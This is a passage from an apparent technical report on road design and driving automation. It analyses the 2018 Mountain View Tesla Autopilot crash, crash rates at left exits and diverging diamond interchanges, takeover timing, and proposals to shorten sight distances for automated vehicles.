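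The car also had no data on the work zone, since its map had the normal speed limit and BlueCruise makes no special allowance for roadworks. The European projects TransAID and HADRIAN have tried to fill such gaps. If road authorities sent out temporary limits digitally, cars would have a second source besides the signs, but in Philadelphia this would have made a difference only if Ford had required the car to obey those limits.

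## The Mountain View crash: a left exit that people and software both misread

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane at a left exit in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work, died of his injuries. People driving manually had been hitting the same barrier for years.

### The exit

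At this point US Highway 101 has seven southbound lanes. The leftmost is a carpool lane that exits to State Route 85. The Tesla was in the lane beside it, a carpool lane that continues along Highway 101. To its right are three ordinary lanes and then two more exit lanes for Route 85. Drivers heading for Route 85 therefore leave on the left if they are using the carpool lane and on the right otherwise. This layout presumably spares carpool drivers from crossing the whole highway to exit, but it combines two of the features that, according to Alexander and Lunenfeld, surprise drivers: a left exit and a lane drop.

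A crash cushion, which telescopes on impact to slow a car gradually, shielded the end of the wall between the two carpool lanes. The NTSB measured the distances from this cushion back to the road markings. The table combines those distances with a reconstruction of the Tesla's last seconds, which investigators based on data stored in the car.

| Distance to the cushion | Road markings and events |
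|---|---|
| 1,540 ft (470 m) | Broken white lines begin to mark the leftmost lane as an exit |
| 940 ft (285 m) | The broken line becomes solid |
| 630 ft (190 m) | The solid line splits in two and the gore opens |
| 560 ft (170 m), 5.9 s before impact | Autopilot steers left |
| 375 ft (115 m), 3.9 s before impact | The Tesla is fully inside the gore and starts to speed up |
| 0 | The Tesla hits the cushion at 70.8 mph |

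The gore was plain pavement between two white lines. Diagonal stripes or chevrons to keep drivers out are optional, and this gore had none. It was 17.5 feet wide at the cushion, so if it widened evenly, then 200 feet before the wall it was about as wide as a traffic lane. The gore's right-hand line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had worn away over much of the gore's first half, while the left-hand line was much clearer. Where the right-hand line was missing, the Tesla's lane and the gore would have looked like a single widening lane.

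### The last six seconds

The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but the Tesla was travelling at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind another car. Just after the gore opened, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. The car gave no warning. The vehicle ahead stayed in its lane, so within two seconds the Tesla had no vehicle to follow and began accelerating towards its set speed. It sped up from 62 to 71 mph before the impact, which increased the car's kinetic energy by about 30%. The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not crash cushions.

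Investigators could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost the lane briefly, detected a stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera from ahead and slightly to the left. But when investigators drove the same stretch four days later, at about the same time of day, they noticed only minor glare and could see both lines of the gore, so an attentive driver could probably have coped with the worn paint even if the software could not.

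The driver was probably looking at his phone. A strategy game was open on it, and its data use was consistent with online play, though the logs could not show whether he was holding the phone. Two traffic cones stood beside the gore and a plastic barricade lay on the ground directly ahead of him, but he did not brake or steer.

### Two mornings when the driver corrected the car

Autopilot had probably made this mistake before. The driver's family and a friend told investigators that it had steered towards this gore many times. The NTSB examined 15 days of data from his morning commutes and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autosteer turned left and he steered back to the right within two seconds. The car detected his hands on the wheel both times.

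The data did not include GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from the driver's usual route and timing. In a text message that supports their inference, he told a friend on 19 March that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" where Route 85 splits off.

These two mornings are the case's best evidence about the human fallback, which failed because the driver was not watching. There is no sign that the layout confused him, although a left exit with worn lines looks like a bad place to rely on a person. He knew the exit and corrected the car quickly when his hands were on the wheel. On the day of the crash, if he had looked up two seconds after the car turned left, he would still have had almost four seconds to brake or steer.

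He also knew about the problem. Four days after sending that message, he used Autopilot on the same stretch with a game open. The game was active during his commute on 19 March too, but his phone logs don't record whether he was playing when he corrected the steering. Each successful correction may have made him more confident that he could catch the next mistake, but nobody can confirm that now. His case suggests that telling drivers where their automation tends to fail will not always make them watch the road there.

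The layout made his inattention more dangerous because the pavement that the Tesla drifted onto ended at a wall. If a car drifts out of its lane beside a wide shoulder, the driver may have several seconds to notice before it hits anything.

### How often people hit the same barrier

Vehicles had damaged the cushion at least 12 times between January 2006 and the Tesla crash. At least five of those collisions happened in the last three years before the crash, and one of the five was fatal. Another vehicle hit the cushion two months after the Tesla did. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) found that this cushion had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in its highway district, which covers nine counties around San Francisco.

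The counts are weaker evidence than they seem that both people and software found this exit hard to read, partly because the NTSB compared it only with other left exits. The comparison shows that something was wrong at this exit, but not whether left exits are worse than right exits.

The NTSB also did not adjust the counts for traffic. This part of Highway 101 carries about 245,000 vehicles a day in both directions, and a busy exit might have more collisions than a quiet one even if each driver were equally safe. Caltrans, the state transport department, publishes average crash rates for different types of ramp, and comparing the site with those would be more informative. According to *Safety Board Says CHP, Caltrans Lapses Played Part in Delayed Repairs*, an article by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the site had more crashes into its cushion than any other left exit in the Bay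 Area. But KQED reported in another article that street-level photographs showed a simple guardrail there in 2011, so the 12 cases may not all involve the same kind of barrier.

Some of the drivers who hit the cushion may not have misread the exit. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a 31-year-old man driving a Toyota Prius by hand hit it at more than 75 mph at 10:30 p.m. The television reporter Noyes wrote that police had allegedly arrested him for driving under the influence. A drunk or speeding driver might hit a barrier anywhere, though a barrier between two lanes is easier to hit than one beyond a shoulder. To find out how many drivers misread the exit, researchers would need the police report on each collision, including whether the driver was changing lanes at the last moment.

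In a blog post quoted in *Tesla defends Autopilot record after feds launch investigation into fatal crash* (2018), Tesla said that its customers had driven this stretch with Autopilot on roughly 85,000 times since 2015, with no accident that it knew of. This record is weak evidence of safety because collisions at the exit were rare for all vehicles. If half the daily traffic was southbound, about 134 million vehicles passed the exit in the three years before the crash, and at least five hit the cushion, or roughly one in 27 million. Even if cars on Autopilot had been 100 times as likely to hit it as the average vehicle, they would still have had about a 73% chance of completing 85,000 trips without a collision. Tesla's figure also leaves out near misses, such as the two that this driver corrected.

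The opposite calculation is no better. One collision in about 85,000 trips is roughly 300 times the overall rate, but that figure rests on a single crash, and this exit is being examined only because of that crash. Most of the other vehicles were also in lanes far from the gore. We cannot tell from these numbers whether Autopilot was more or less likely than a person to hit this barrier.

### A coach driver who mistook a gore for a lane

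A crash elsewhere on Highway 101 is clearer evidence that people can misread a gore. Early on 19 January 2016, in darkness and rain, a coach hit a crash cushion in San Jose. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication, reported that the driver thought he was in the connector lane when he was heading for a concrete barrier. According to the NTSB, Caltrans had not properly marked the area between the lanes. A collision 44 days earlier had also damaged the cushion, which was still missing the reflective marker meant to make it visible at night.

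The coach driver and the Tesla's software both treated a gore as somewhere to drive. The coach driver had little light and no reflective marker, while the Tesla was on a dry road in sunshine, with lines a person could see. A road authority that tested its markings only with human drivers in daylight could miss both problems.

The NTSB's *Motorcoach Override of Elevated Exit Ramp* (2008) describes another exit crash, in Atlanta in 2007. Before dawn, a motorcoach carrying a university baseball team left the interstate from the carpool lane and overrode an elevated exit ramp. This suggests that exits from carpool lanes deserve attention. But safety boards investigate unusually serious crashes, so three of their cases cannot show how common the problem is.

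### Crash rates at left exits

A more systematic comparison comes from Florida. In *Operational and safety performance left side ramps freeway diverge areas*, Zhou and colleagues (2010) compared crashes at 11 left exits with crashes at 63 similar right exits. They also filmed traffic at four of the left exits to count conflicts, which are near misses or moments when one driver forces another to react.

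The left exits had more crashes on average, a higher crash rate and a larger share of severe crashes, but *Safety performance evaluation of left‐side off‐ramps at freeway diverge areas* reports that only the difference in severe crashes was statistically significant, and only by the lenient 10% standard. The CMF Clearinghouse, a database that road engineers use to estimate the effects of design changes, gives the overall result in its entry *CMF / CRF Details* as 1.49 times as many crashes at left exits. The standard error is 0.26, which gives a 95% range of about 0.97 to 2.0. Left exits could therefore have twice as many crashes as right exits, or about the same number.

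This is moderate evidence that left exits are worse, and much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of left exits. Zhou's team also compared different exits rather than the same exits before and after a change, so left exits may differ in other ways that cause crashes. For example, engineers may build them where space is short.

The usual design advice on left exits is stronger than the crash data support. AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, tells designers to avoid them where they can. This advice makes sense for a new interchange, where choosing a right exit may cost little, but it is a weaker reason to rebuild an existing one, especially if carpool drivers would then have to cross several busy lanes to reach the exit.

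It is also unclear whether having the exit on the left contributed to the Tesla crash. The driver passed it several times a week, so it is very unlikely to have surprised him. If Tesla's engineers were right about the worn line, the software could have made the same mistake at a right exit with a similarly worn line. The left-hand layout plausibly explains some of the collisions by human drivers, but the worn paint better explains what Autopilot did.

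### Whether better markings would have prevented the crash

Repainting the worn line would have been the cheapest change that might have kept the Tesla in its lane and prevented the crash. Nobody established exactly how the software failed, so it is not certain that this would have worked. Caltrans repainted the lines after the crash.

In July 2018 Caltrans also added chevrons inside the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that these would not have changed how Autosteer behaved with the car's software version, though they might help newer versions. The NTSB therefore concluded that their absence probably did not contribute to the crash. It had to rely on Tesla's account, which is fairly credible because the company would have gained from blaming the road.

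Chevrons could still have helped human drivers, especially at night or in the rain, when a plain gore looks most like a lane. It is unknown whether they did here, because the next collision with the cushion came in May, before Caltrans had painted the chevrons, and the NTSB's account includes no count of collisions after the painting.

A 2018 test by the American Automobile Association provides a little more evidence that automation tends to reach its limits on unusual roads. According to the NTSB, the four Level 2 cars tested did best on open freeways and struggled in moderate traffic and where one freeway led into another. Most could not stay in their lane on curves. This fits the idea that difficult roads produce more takeovers, though a test designed to find weaknesses cannot measure how often ordinary drivers encounter them.

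### Limits on where Autopilot worked

Tesla told its customers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous, so this stretch was arguably outside the system's operational design domain. But drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings, and Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. A driver at 65 mph cannot realistically inspect the paint ahead and switch the system off before every worn patch.

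The NTSB repeated its earlier recommendation that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions for which it was designed. Banning Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have covered two fatal Tesla crashes the board had investigated in Florida, where lorries crossed the road in front of the cars. But Highway 101 is the kind of divided highway Autopilot was meant for, so Tesla would have had to block or modify Autopilot at the Mountain View exit. Tesla's data might have shown where drivers repeatedly steered against the automation, but the company told investigators that it had no analysis of drivers' habits.

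### Whether a warning would have come in time

Autopilot monitored the driver by detecting small turning forces on the steering wheel. On this kind of road, he could keep his hands off the wheel for three minutes before getting a visual warning. Autopilot had warned him earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes, although his hands had come off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

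A shorter time limit might not have helped. In the last minute, the car detected no force on the wheel 43% of the time, but the final hands-off period began only about six seconds before the impact. UN rules in Europe then required a visual warning after 15 seconds, which would have been too late for that period. With stricter warnings earlier in the trip, the driver might have put the phone away, or he might just have learned to touch the wheel more often. A camera would have been more likely to detect that he was looking at a phone, although the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash shows that cameras can miss a phone.

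A warning when the software lost track of its lane would have been more useful. Tesla added one in June 2018. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, it sounds immediately when Autosteer detects unusual lane lines, or when it finds no valid lane and there is no vehicle ahead. A warning when the Tesla turned left would have given its driver 5.9 seconds, longer than the average response in the takeover experiments, even allowing for a phone in his hand. He would probably have had time to brake or steer. But the software gives no such warning if it mistakes a gore for a lane with full confidence, and the NTSB did not know whether the update would have prevented the crash.

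The car could also have stopped itself. When it was fully inside the gore, it was travelling at 62 mph, 375 feet from the cushion. Braking at about 3.4 m/s² would have stopped it in time, and UN Regulation 157 lets a Level 3 car brake harder than that when nobody takes over. But the car would have had to recognise a stationary barrier reliably from nearly 400 feet away, and the US tests of emergency braking used only vehicles as targets, at up to 45 mph. Tesla later added a feature that warns the driver and brakes based on whether the space ahead is drivable.

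Between 14 and 23 March, Tesla tried 13 times to send the car a software update that was available before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. The update was meant to improve how the system processed camera images in general, and nothing shows that it would have corrected this mistake. Even so, a firm that fixes safety problems by wireless update has to consider the cars it cannot reach.

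### The broken cushion

Repairing the cushion would not have prevented the collision, but it is the change most likely to have saved the Tesla driver's life. The Prius crash had left the cushion fully collapsed, so the Tesla hit something close to a solid wall. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

Its best evidence is the Prius crash, because the Prius hit the same cushion at a higher speed when the cushion still worked. The Prius driver's speed changed by more than the Tesla driver's, but over a longer time, so the forces on him were lower. He had a broken finger and a small tear in the inner layer of his aorta. In crash tests, the same model of cushion also kept the forces within survivable limits. The comparisons are not exact, since a Prius is much lighter than a Model X and the tests took place at about 60 mph, so "most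 likely" seems about right.

The fatal collision in the previous three years fits the same pattern. In November 2015 a 67-year-old man died after his Lexus hit the crash cushion at this exit. Caltrans had not repaired the cushion after another collision more than 45 days earlier, and did not replace it until late December. Another repair in 2017 took from January to April.

Caltrans's rule was to repair a damaged cushion within a week, but it often did not know about the damage or was slow to act on it. After the Prius crash, the California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage. Two Caltrans workers noticed it eight days later, on 20 March, and put out cones and a barricade. Storm duty and a shortage of staff then delayed the repair. The local depot had no spare cushion, and the two at a neighbouring depot were reserved for other sites. Caltrans installed a new one on 26 March, three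 days after the Tesla crash.

Caltrans met its one-week repair target, counted from the day it found the damage. The missing police report probably mattered more than the repair time. If Caltrans had learned of the damage on 12 March and met its target, the cushion would have been working four days before the Tesla arrived. Caltrans also had reason to expect repair problems, because in April 2017, after the San Jose coach crash, the NTSB had asked it to make its work-order system flag overdue repairs. More than two years later, the NTSB had received no formal reply.

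Good paint helps a driver or a camera read the road, and driver monitoring helps only if the driver responds. A crash cushion works even when the driver and the automation have both failed, and it protects people in older cars too. It doesn't stop a car from entering the gore, and at a site where vehicles hit it this often, it must be repaired quickly to be much use. After the NTSB's 2019 recommendation, California arranged for contractors to repair damaged cushions within 48 hours of a report when its own crews could not. Even if the 48 hours had started only when Caltrans workers found this cushion damaged, it would have been repaired by 22 March, the day before the crash.

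## The diverging diamond interchange: unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

The diverging diamond interchange is good evidence that people can handle some surprising layouts well. It puts American drivers on the left side of the road, yet injury crashes have fallen by 40 to 55% where it has replaced an ordinary interchange. Left exits also surprise drivers, but they are probably more dangerous than right exits.

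### One car's route

Imagine a driver heading east on a city street that passes under a freeway. She wants to go north on the freeway, which means turning left. At an ordinary diamond interchange, she would pass under the bridge, wait for a green arrow or a gap, and turn across the oncoming traffic. At a diverging diamond, her route is different:

1. Before the bridge, the street bends and she reaches a traffic light.
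2. On green, she crosses diagonally to the left side of the street while oncoming traffic waits at a red light.
3. She passes under the freeway on the left, with a barrier between her and the oncoming traffic on her right.
4. She turns left onto the ramp without stopping, because no oncoming traffic is in her way.

A driver who is going straight on continues to a second light and crosses back to the right.

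Engineers adopted the layout mainly to relieve congestion cheaply. Left-turning traffic no longer needs its own green arrow or a lane to wait in. Missouri planned one at Front Street in Kansas City. The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) *Drivers' Evaluation of the Diverging Diamond Interchange* reports the state's estimate that it would cost half as much as enlarging the ordinary interchange, because it needed four lanes under the freeway instead of eight. The state also estimated that it would run at 60% of its capacity, compared with 95% for the ordinary layout.

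Another argument for the diverging diamond was safety, because it has fewer places where vehicles' paths cross, and crossing paths produce the most severe collisions. The *Diverging Diamond Interchange Informational Guide* (2014) lists two such places, compared with ten at an ordinary diamond. FHWA's earlier count was two compared with four, so the size of the improvement depends on how engineers count.

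The obvious worry was that drivers would keep right at the first light out of habit and enter the oncoming lanes. This mistake looked easy to make in the drawings that engineers took to public meetings.

### Seventy-four drivers in a simulator

FHWA tested the Kansas City design in a simulator before any diverging diamond had opened in the United States. It recruited 74 drivers, 33 of them over 65, and told them nothing about the layout. Each driver made six trips through each of three interchanges: the planned one, a version of it with fewer signs and markings, and an ordinary diamond. There was no other traffic for them to follow.

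No driver of any age took the wrong side at a crossover in 1,041 opportunities. That total overstates the evidence about drivers new to the layout, because it was no longer new to them after a trip or two. If we count only each driver's first encounter, there were about 74 without an error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

Drivers made five wrong-way turns elsewhere, three of them at the ordinary diamond. One older woman made the same mistake once in each layout, turning left onto an exit ramp. FHWA partly blamed a misleading arrow on an overhead sign, which the researchers had included by accident. Drivers ran red lights at similar rates in all three layouts. They drove through the crossovers at about 24 mph, compared with 34 mph at the same points in the ordinary diamond.

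Later simulator studies are less reassuring. In *Diverging diamond interchanges*, Meuleners and Roberts (2020) tested 201 Western Australians aged 18 to 80. Drivers kept to the speed limit less well and ran more red lights at the diverging diamond than at a standard intersection. Other measures of their driving did not differ significantly.

Puerto Rico's first diverging diamond opened in 2023. Valdés, Figueroa-Medina and Perelló (2025) used a simulator to improve its signs and markings, and critical driver errors fell by 47% (*Driving simulator analysis of the first time driving on a diverging diamond interchange*). First-time drivers evidently make mistakes at these interchanges, many of them avoidable.

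### Wrong-way driving on real roads

For *Long-Term Monitoring of Wrong-Way Maneuvers at Diverging Diamond Interchanges*, Vaughan, Jagadish and colleagues (2015) filmed five American sites for six months. The guide's figures for those sites total 156 unintentional wrong-way movements, or about six per million vehicles. Drivers made them more often at night, and more often at the first crossover than at the second. The researchers found no crashes linked to these movements.

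Front Street, the interchange that FHWA had simulated, accounted for 97 of the 156 wrong-way movements. The simulator experiment had not revealed this problem, but it was unlikely to. Even at Front Street's rate, an experiment with 1,041 opportunities for a wrong-way movement would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

The guide suggests several reasons for Front Street's high rate. The two directions of traffic cross at about 30 degrees instead of the recommended 45, so the oncoming lanes probably look too much like a continuation of the driver's own. Traffic is also fairly light, so there is often no line of waiting cars to show a driver which lanes to avoid. The lack of waiting cars may also explain the errors at night.

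### Crashes before and after

FHWA (2017) compared crashes before and after the change at seven early sites, including the five that Vaughan's team filmed. The site in Lexington, Kentucky, for example, had 621 crashes in the five years before and 261 in the three years after. Over the same periods, crashes at similar places that kept their old layout went from 658 to 531. If Lexington had followed that trend, it would have had about 501 crashes after the change, so the actual number was 48% lower than expected.

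| Interchange | Wrong-way movements per million vehicles | Change in all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front Street, Kansas City | 24.5 | −49% |
| Winton Road, Rochester | 7.9 | −22% |
| Bessemer Street, Alcoa | 2.5 | +2% |
| Dorsett Road, Maryland Heights | 1.9 | −42% |
| Harrodsburg Road, Lexington | 0.3 | −48% |

The site with by far the most wrong-way driving also had the largest fall in crashes. Five sites are too few to say how errors and crashes are related, and the results for Rochester and Alcoa could be due to chance. But wrong-way driving did not cancel out the benefit at Front Street.

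Two larger studies followed. Nye, Cunningham and Byrom (2019), in *A National-Level Safety Evaluation of Diverging Diamond Interchanges*, also used comparison sites. Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic safety evaluation of diverging diamond interchanges based on nationwide implementation data*, combined that method with two others. Their injury figures include fatal crashes.

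| Study | Sample | All crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHWA | 7 sites in 4 states | −33% | −41% |
| Nye and colleagues | 26 sites in 11 states | −37% | −54% |
| Abdelrahman and colleagues | 80 sites in 24 states | −14% | −44% |

FHWA's figures exclude Dorsett Road, where builders also moved a neighbouring junction. The effect on all crashes is uncertain, since the largest study found by far the smallest reduction. The effect on injuries is more consistent. It is also plausible, because both of the larger studies found that crashes between vehicles on crossing paths fell by more than half, and the bends slow everyone down. At seven sites with speed limits of 30 to 45 mph, drivers with a clear road took the crossovers at 24 to 29 mph.

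Selection bias is a smaller problem here than in many road-safety studies because states usually chose these sites for their congestion rather than their crashes. When an authority rebuilds a junction after a few unusually bad years, crashes will probably fall whatever it builds. Even at the sites chosen for congestion, some of the benefit may come from shorter queues, or from the fresh paint and new signals that any rebuilding brings.

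Nye's team also found that crashes fell by about 36% at night and 35% by day. If wrong-way driving in the dark were causing many crashes, the reduction at night should have been smaller.

However, averages can hide problems in the first week after an interchange opens. In March 2024 Florida opened a diverging diamond at Sand Lake Road in Orlando, an interchange used by about 115,000 vehicles a day, according to FDOT's *New ramp system at I-4 and Sand Lake Road*. FOX 35 Orlando's *Deadly wrong-way crash shuts down traffic on I-4 in Orlando* reported that three days later, at about 5:30 a.m., a 21-year-old man drove the wrong way, hit a Jeep and died. WDBO's *New I-4 diverging diamond interchange at Sand Lake Road causes confusion* reported that he had turned onto an exit ramp, and that the station's traffic presenter had seen several other drivers go the wrong way that week.

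Drivers also enter exit ramps the wrong way at ordinary interchanges, so the new layout may not have caused this crash. But the timing is suspicious, and the statistics cannot rule out a dangerous opening period. FHWA counted crashes from opening day at its four Missouri sites, where a few bad days would barely affect a total covering two to four years. In Kentucky and New York, it left out the first months.

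### What it means to handle a road badly

The diverging diamond looks worse if we judge it by how new it is, or by the errors people make when they first use it, than if we compare its crashes and injuries with those of the layout it replaced.

Novelty is a reason to test a layout, but by itself it predicts little about safety. The mistakes drivers make on first use are more informative, because they show which sign or kerb is failing, and engineers can find them before anything is built. But a mistake matters only if it hurts someone or could easily have done so. A driver who strays into an empty lane at 25 mph has more chance to recover than one who turns across fast oncoming traffic, and drivers routinely have to make that turn at an ordinary diamond interchange.

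The best definition is therefore that people handle a road feature poorly if, for the same traffic, more of them are hurt there than at the layout that would be used instead. By this standard, they handle the diverging diamond well and probably handle left exits poorly, although the evidence on left exits is thinner.

This definition has a drawback for takeovers, because crash totals mostly reflect people who know the interchange and have been driving all along. In surveys near several sites, drivers generally said that the layout was no more complex than an ordinary one, but that they often saw other people confused by it. Someone who has just looked up from a screen may resemble those confused drivers more than the regular users. Errors by first-time users should count for more when deciding where a car should hand over control than when deciding whether to build the interchange.

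### How guidance deals with surprise

Human factors guidance is based on driver expectancy, and its simplest advice is to build what drivers expect. Where a road has to differ from what they expect, designers should warn drivers early and make the right path obvious.

The World Road Association (PIARC) advises giving drivers about six seconds to adapt to a change in the road. The National Academies' handbook, NCHRP Report 600, covers decision sight distance, which is the distance a driver needs to notice something unexpected, choose a response and carry it out. American design values allow about 14 seconds for a change of speed or path on a city street. At 40 mph, a car travels 107 metres in six seconds and 250 metres in 14 seconds. Six seconds may be enough for a simple change, but a driver at a diverging diamond has to read the signs, choose a lane and accept that traffic is about to cross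 to the other side of the road.

Signs also have to work for people who barely look at them. Missouri's engineers worried that drivers, who nearly always see the "keep right" symbol, might not notice that the standard "keep left" symbol was different, so they chose a sign with the words on it. The misleading arrow in FHWA's simulator pointed diagonally left, and some drivers turned at once, one ramp too early. An arrow that went straight up before bending left would have shown that they had to pass under the bridge first.

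The shape of a road can give drivers some of the guidance they need without signs. In the 1990s the Dutch researchers Theeuwes and Godthelp called a road self-explaining if its appearance alone leads drivers to behave safely. A well-built diverging diamond comes fairly close, because the bend points the car at the correct lanes. Drivers in FHWA's study did not make more crossover errors when the researchers removed some of the signs, though FHWA thought the sample too small to justify leaving those signs out on a real road.

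Small design details can mislead drivers. In Missouri's original plan, drivers turning left off the freeway could see a way into the oncoming lanes, so the engineers lengthened the median to block it. At Rochester, the authority had closed an outer lane with paint instead of a kerb, which the guide suggests may have left drivers room to make mistakes. Drivers turning right off the freeway may also look the wrong way for traffic. NC State's *How ITRE helped build better diverging diamond interchanges* describes how researchers used a simulator to find a median shape that gets drivers to look the right way.

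### Taking over inside the crossover

Nobody seems to have published a test of automated driving or takeovers at a diverging diamond, so the risk has to be inferred. UN Regulation 157 does not allow the Level 3 systems it covers to drive on streets like these. But some Level 2 systems already steer through city junctions, and the UN's broader rule could eventually allow Level 3 there.

Suppose the automation switches off just before the first crossover, and the driver has not been watching. She has missed the signs, the lane arrows and most of the bend. She is used to keeping right, but here she needs to go left. Drivers recorded on video most often went wrong at this point. At night there may be no oncoming cars to alert her to a mistake. She may also be in the wrong lane, since drivers who want the left-hand ramp tend to choose their lane before the first light.

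A takeover between the crossovers would be confusing in a different way. The driver would be on the left side of the street with a barrier on her right, and might brake hard. The second crossover should be easier, because it takes her back to the side she is used to. Drivers on video made fewer errors there, but they had just driven through the first crossover themselves and knew which side they were on.

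The danger may be modest, because speeds are low and a driver who takes over at a red light has time to look around. The simulator drivers also coped with fewer signs. But they were paying attention and saw the whole approach, so their success is weak evidence of how a driver who missed it would do. A useful experiment would issue takeover requests before, inside and after the crossovers, and include a comparison group driving the same route by hand.

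Until someone runs it, it is sensible to complete the handover before the approach begins. At 40 mph, a car travels about 430 metres during a ten-second time budget and the 14 seconds then allowed for reading the road. If there is another junction within that distance, the car should request the takeover before that junction too. A car that can reliably drive the whole interchange could instead wait to hand over until it is well clear on the far side. A Level 2 driver needs to be watching from the approach onwards, and the car could ask for hands on the wheel there.

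Level 3 cars on motorways raise the same problem where an exit ramp leads into a diverging diamond. A driver who took over just before the exit would have only the length of the ramp to slow down, choose a lane and work out where the traffic is coming from. If the request to take over came two kilometres earlier, she would have about a minute less for reading.

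## Proposals to build roads for machine reflexes

A driver who takes over late at a diverging diamond may be confused, but she can still see far enough to stop. Some engineers have proposed roads where she could not see that far. Road standards depend heavily on how quickly people react and how high their eyes are above the road. If software reacts faster and a roof sensor has a longer view, hills could have sharper tops, lanes could be narrower, and junctions could work without traffic lights. Each change would save money, land or time by removing room that a human driver needs.

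### What engineers have proposed

Several proposals start from stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see to stop before hitting something. The roadway engineer David McDonald (2017) suggested removing the human from the formula and cutting its reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second or even 0.3. His later paper, *How Autonomous Vehicles May Influence Vertical Curves, At-Grade Railroad Crossings*, distinguishes roads for automated vehicles only, roads that separate them from other traffic, and roads that everyone shares.

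*Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* (2026) applies the idea to crest curves, the rounded tops that join an uphill slope to a downhill one. It assumes that every vehicle is automated, reacts within half a second, and has a sensor 1.6 to 2 metres above the road. Crest curves could then be 47 to 63% shorter than under Greek design rules.

A road with shorter crests can follow the land more closely, so builders move less earth. In a redesign on paper of a 1.8-kilometre mountain road in Lebanon, assuming a half-second reaction time and a higher viewpoint cut the earth needed for embankments by 47%. But the road needed about 18 times as much excavation as fill, and excavation fell by only 8%, so total earthwork fell by about 10%.

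Narrower lanes could save more on flat ground. *State of Art on Infrastructure for Automated Vehicles* (Farah, 2016) summarises a study for Pennsylvania's transport department by Hayeri, Hendrickson and Biehler, who assumed that all vehicles would be automated and connected by 2040. They thought engineers could narrow the lanes, shoulders and medians to fit in another lane, because these vehicles would keep precisely to their lanes. Ordinary lanes are about 3 to 3.7 metres wide. Some proposals for automated traffic reduce this to 2.5 metres, which would fit four lanes in the space of three standard American ones.

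Dedicated lanes could be introduced while people still drive. Farah also describes a 2014 workshop, written up by Shannon McDonald and Caroline Rodier, whose participants suggested converting carpool lanes for automated cars and imagined fast lanes with short, steeply banked exit ramps that cars could take at 100 mph. These ideas revive the separate lanes of the 1990s Automated Highway System. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* still suggests dedicated lanes so that automated cars can use narrow lanes while people drive alongside. But a dedicated lane has to go over the same crests as the other lanes on its carriageway, even if it is narrower.

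| Proposal | Claimed gain | Must every vehicle be automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter sight distances and sharper crests | Crest curves 47–63% shorter | Yes, on the whole carriageway |
| Lanes about 2.5 m wide | Room for an extra lane | Yes, in those lanes |
| Dedicated fast lanes and ramps | Higher speeds | Yes, in those lanes and on their ramps |
| Junctions with reserved time slots | Much shorter delays | For the full gain, yes, though one design also admits human drivers |

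### How far a driver needs to see

The formula for stopping sight distance has two parts. While the driver reacts, the car keeps going at its original speed *v*, so in a reaction time of *t* seconds it covers *vt*. It then brakes at a steady rate *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds, and the average speed during that time is half of *v*, so the car covers another *v*²/2*a*. The total is:

*S* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

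American designers use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking of 3.4 m/s², values that the National Academies repeat in their 2025 handbook. About 90% of drivers brake harder than 3.4 m/s², according to TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas design manual. The table applies the formula at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second.

| Who is braking | Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
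|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the US standard | 2.5 s | 76 m | 137 m | 214 m |
| Driver who has just taken over | 3.0 s | 92 m | 137 m | 229 m |
| Automated car | 0.5 s | 15 m | 137 m | 153 m |

The automated car needs 61 metres less to stop, entirely because it reacts faster. The braking distance is the same because the proposals assume the same brakes and tyres.

The half-second figure is open to doubt because it covers only the time between the car recognising an obstacle and braking. The human figure of 2.5 seconds starts when the obstacle comes into view, so it includes the time to notice the obstacle and work out what it is. Recognition can be the slow part for a machine too. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the car first identified the stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before hitting it. A better sensor would identify obstacles much earlier, but a fair comparison has to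 time the car and the driver from the same point. At this speed the car travels 31 metres each second, and if it took two seconds to recognise an obstacle, it would save no distance over a human driver.

The reaction time assumed for human drivers may also be too cautious. In *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) presented research on roughly 3,900 crashes and near-crashes recorded in ordinary people's cars. Drivers took an average of 1.3 seconds to react, and 90% reacted within 2.2 seconds. They recommend using 2.2 seconds in the standard and assuming slightly harder braking on fast roads. These changes would reduce the required sight distance at 110 km/h to about 197 metres, which is more than a quarter of the reduction that automation would allow, even with people still driving.

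### Over the top of a hill

On a crest, the road blocks the view. Engineers build the curve as a parabola, so the surface drops below a tangent line in proportion to the square of the distance from the point where the line touches the road. For a curve of length *L* that joins two slopes differing by *A* per cent, the drop at distance *x* from that point is *Ax*²/(200*L*).

The driver's longest line of sight just touches the road between her eyes and the obstacle. If her eyes are at height *h*₁, she can be √(200*Lh*₁/*A*) from the touching point. An obstacle of height *h*₂ can be √(200*Lh*₂/*A*) beyond it. Adding the two distances gives how far she can see, and rearranging gives the length of curve she needs:

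*L* = *AS*²/[200(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)²]

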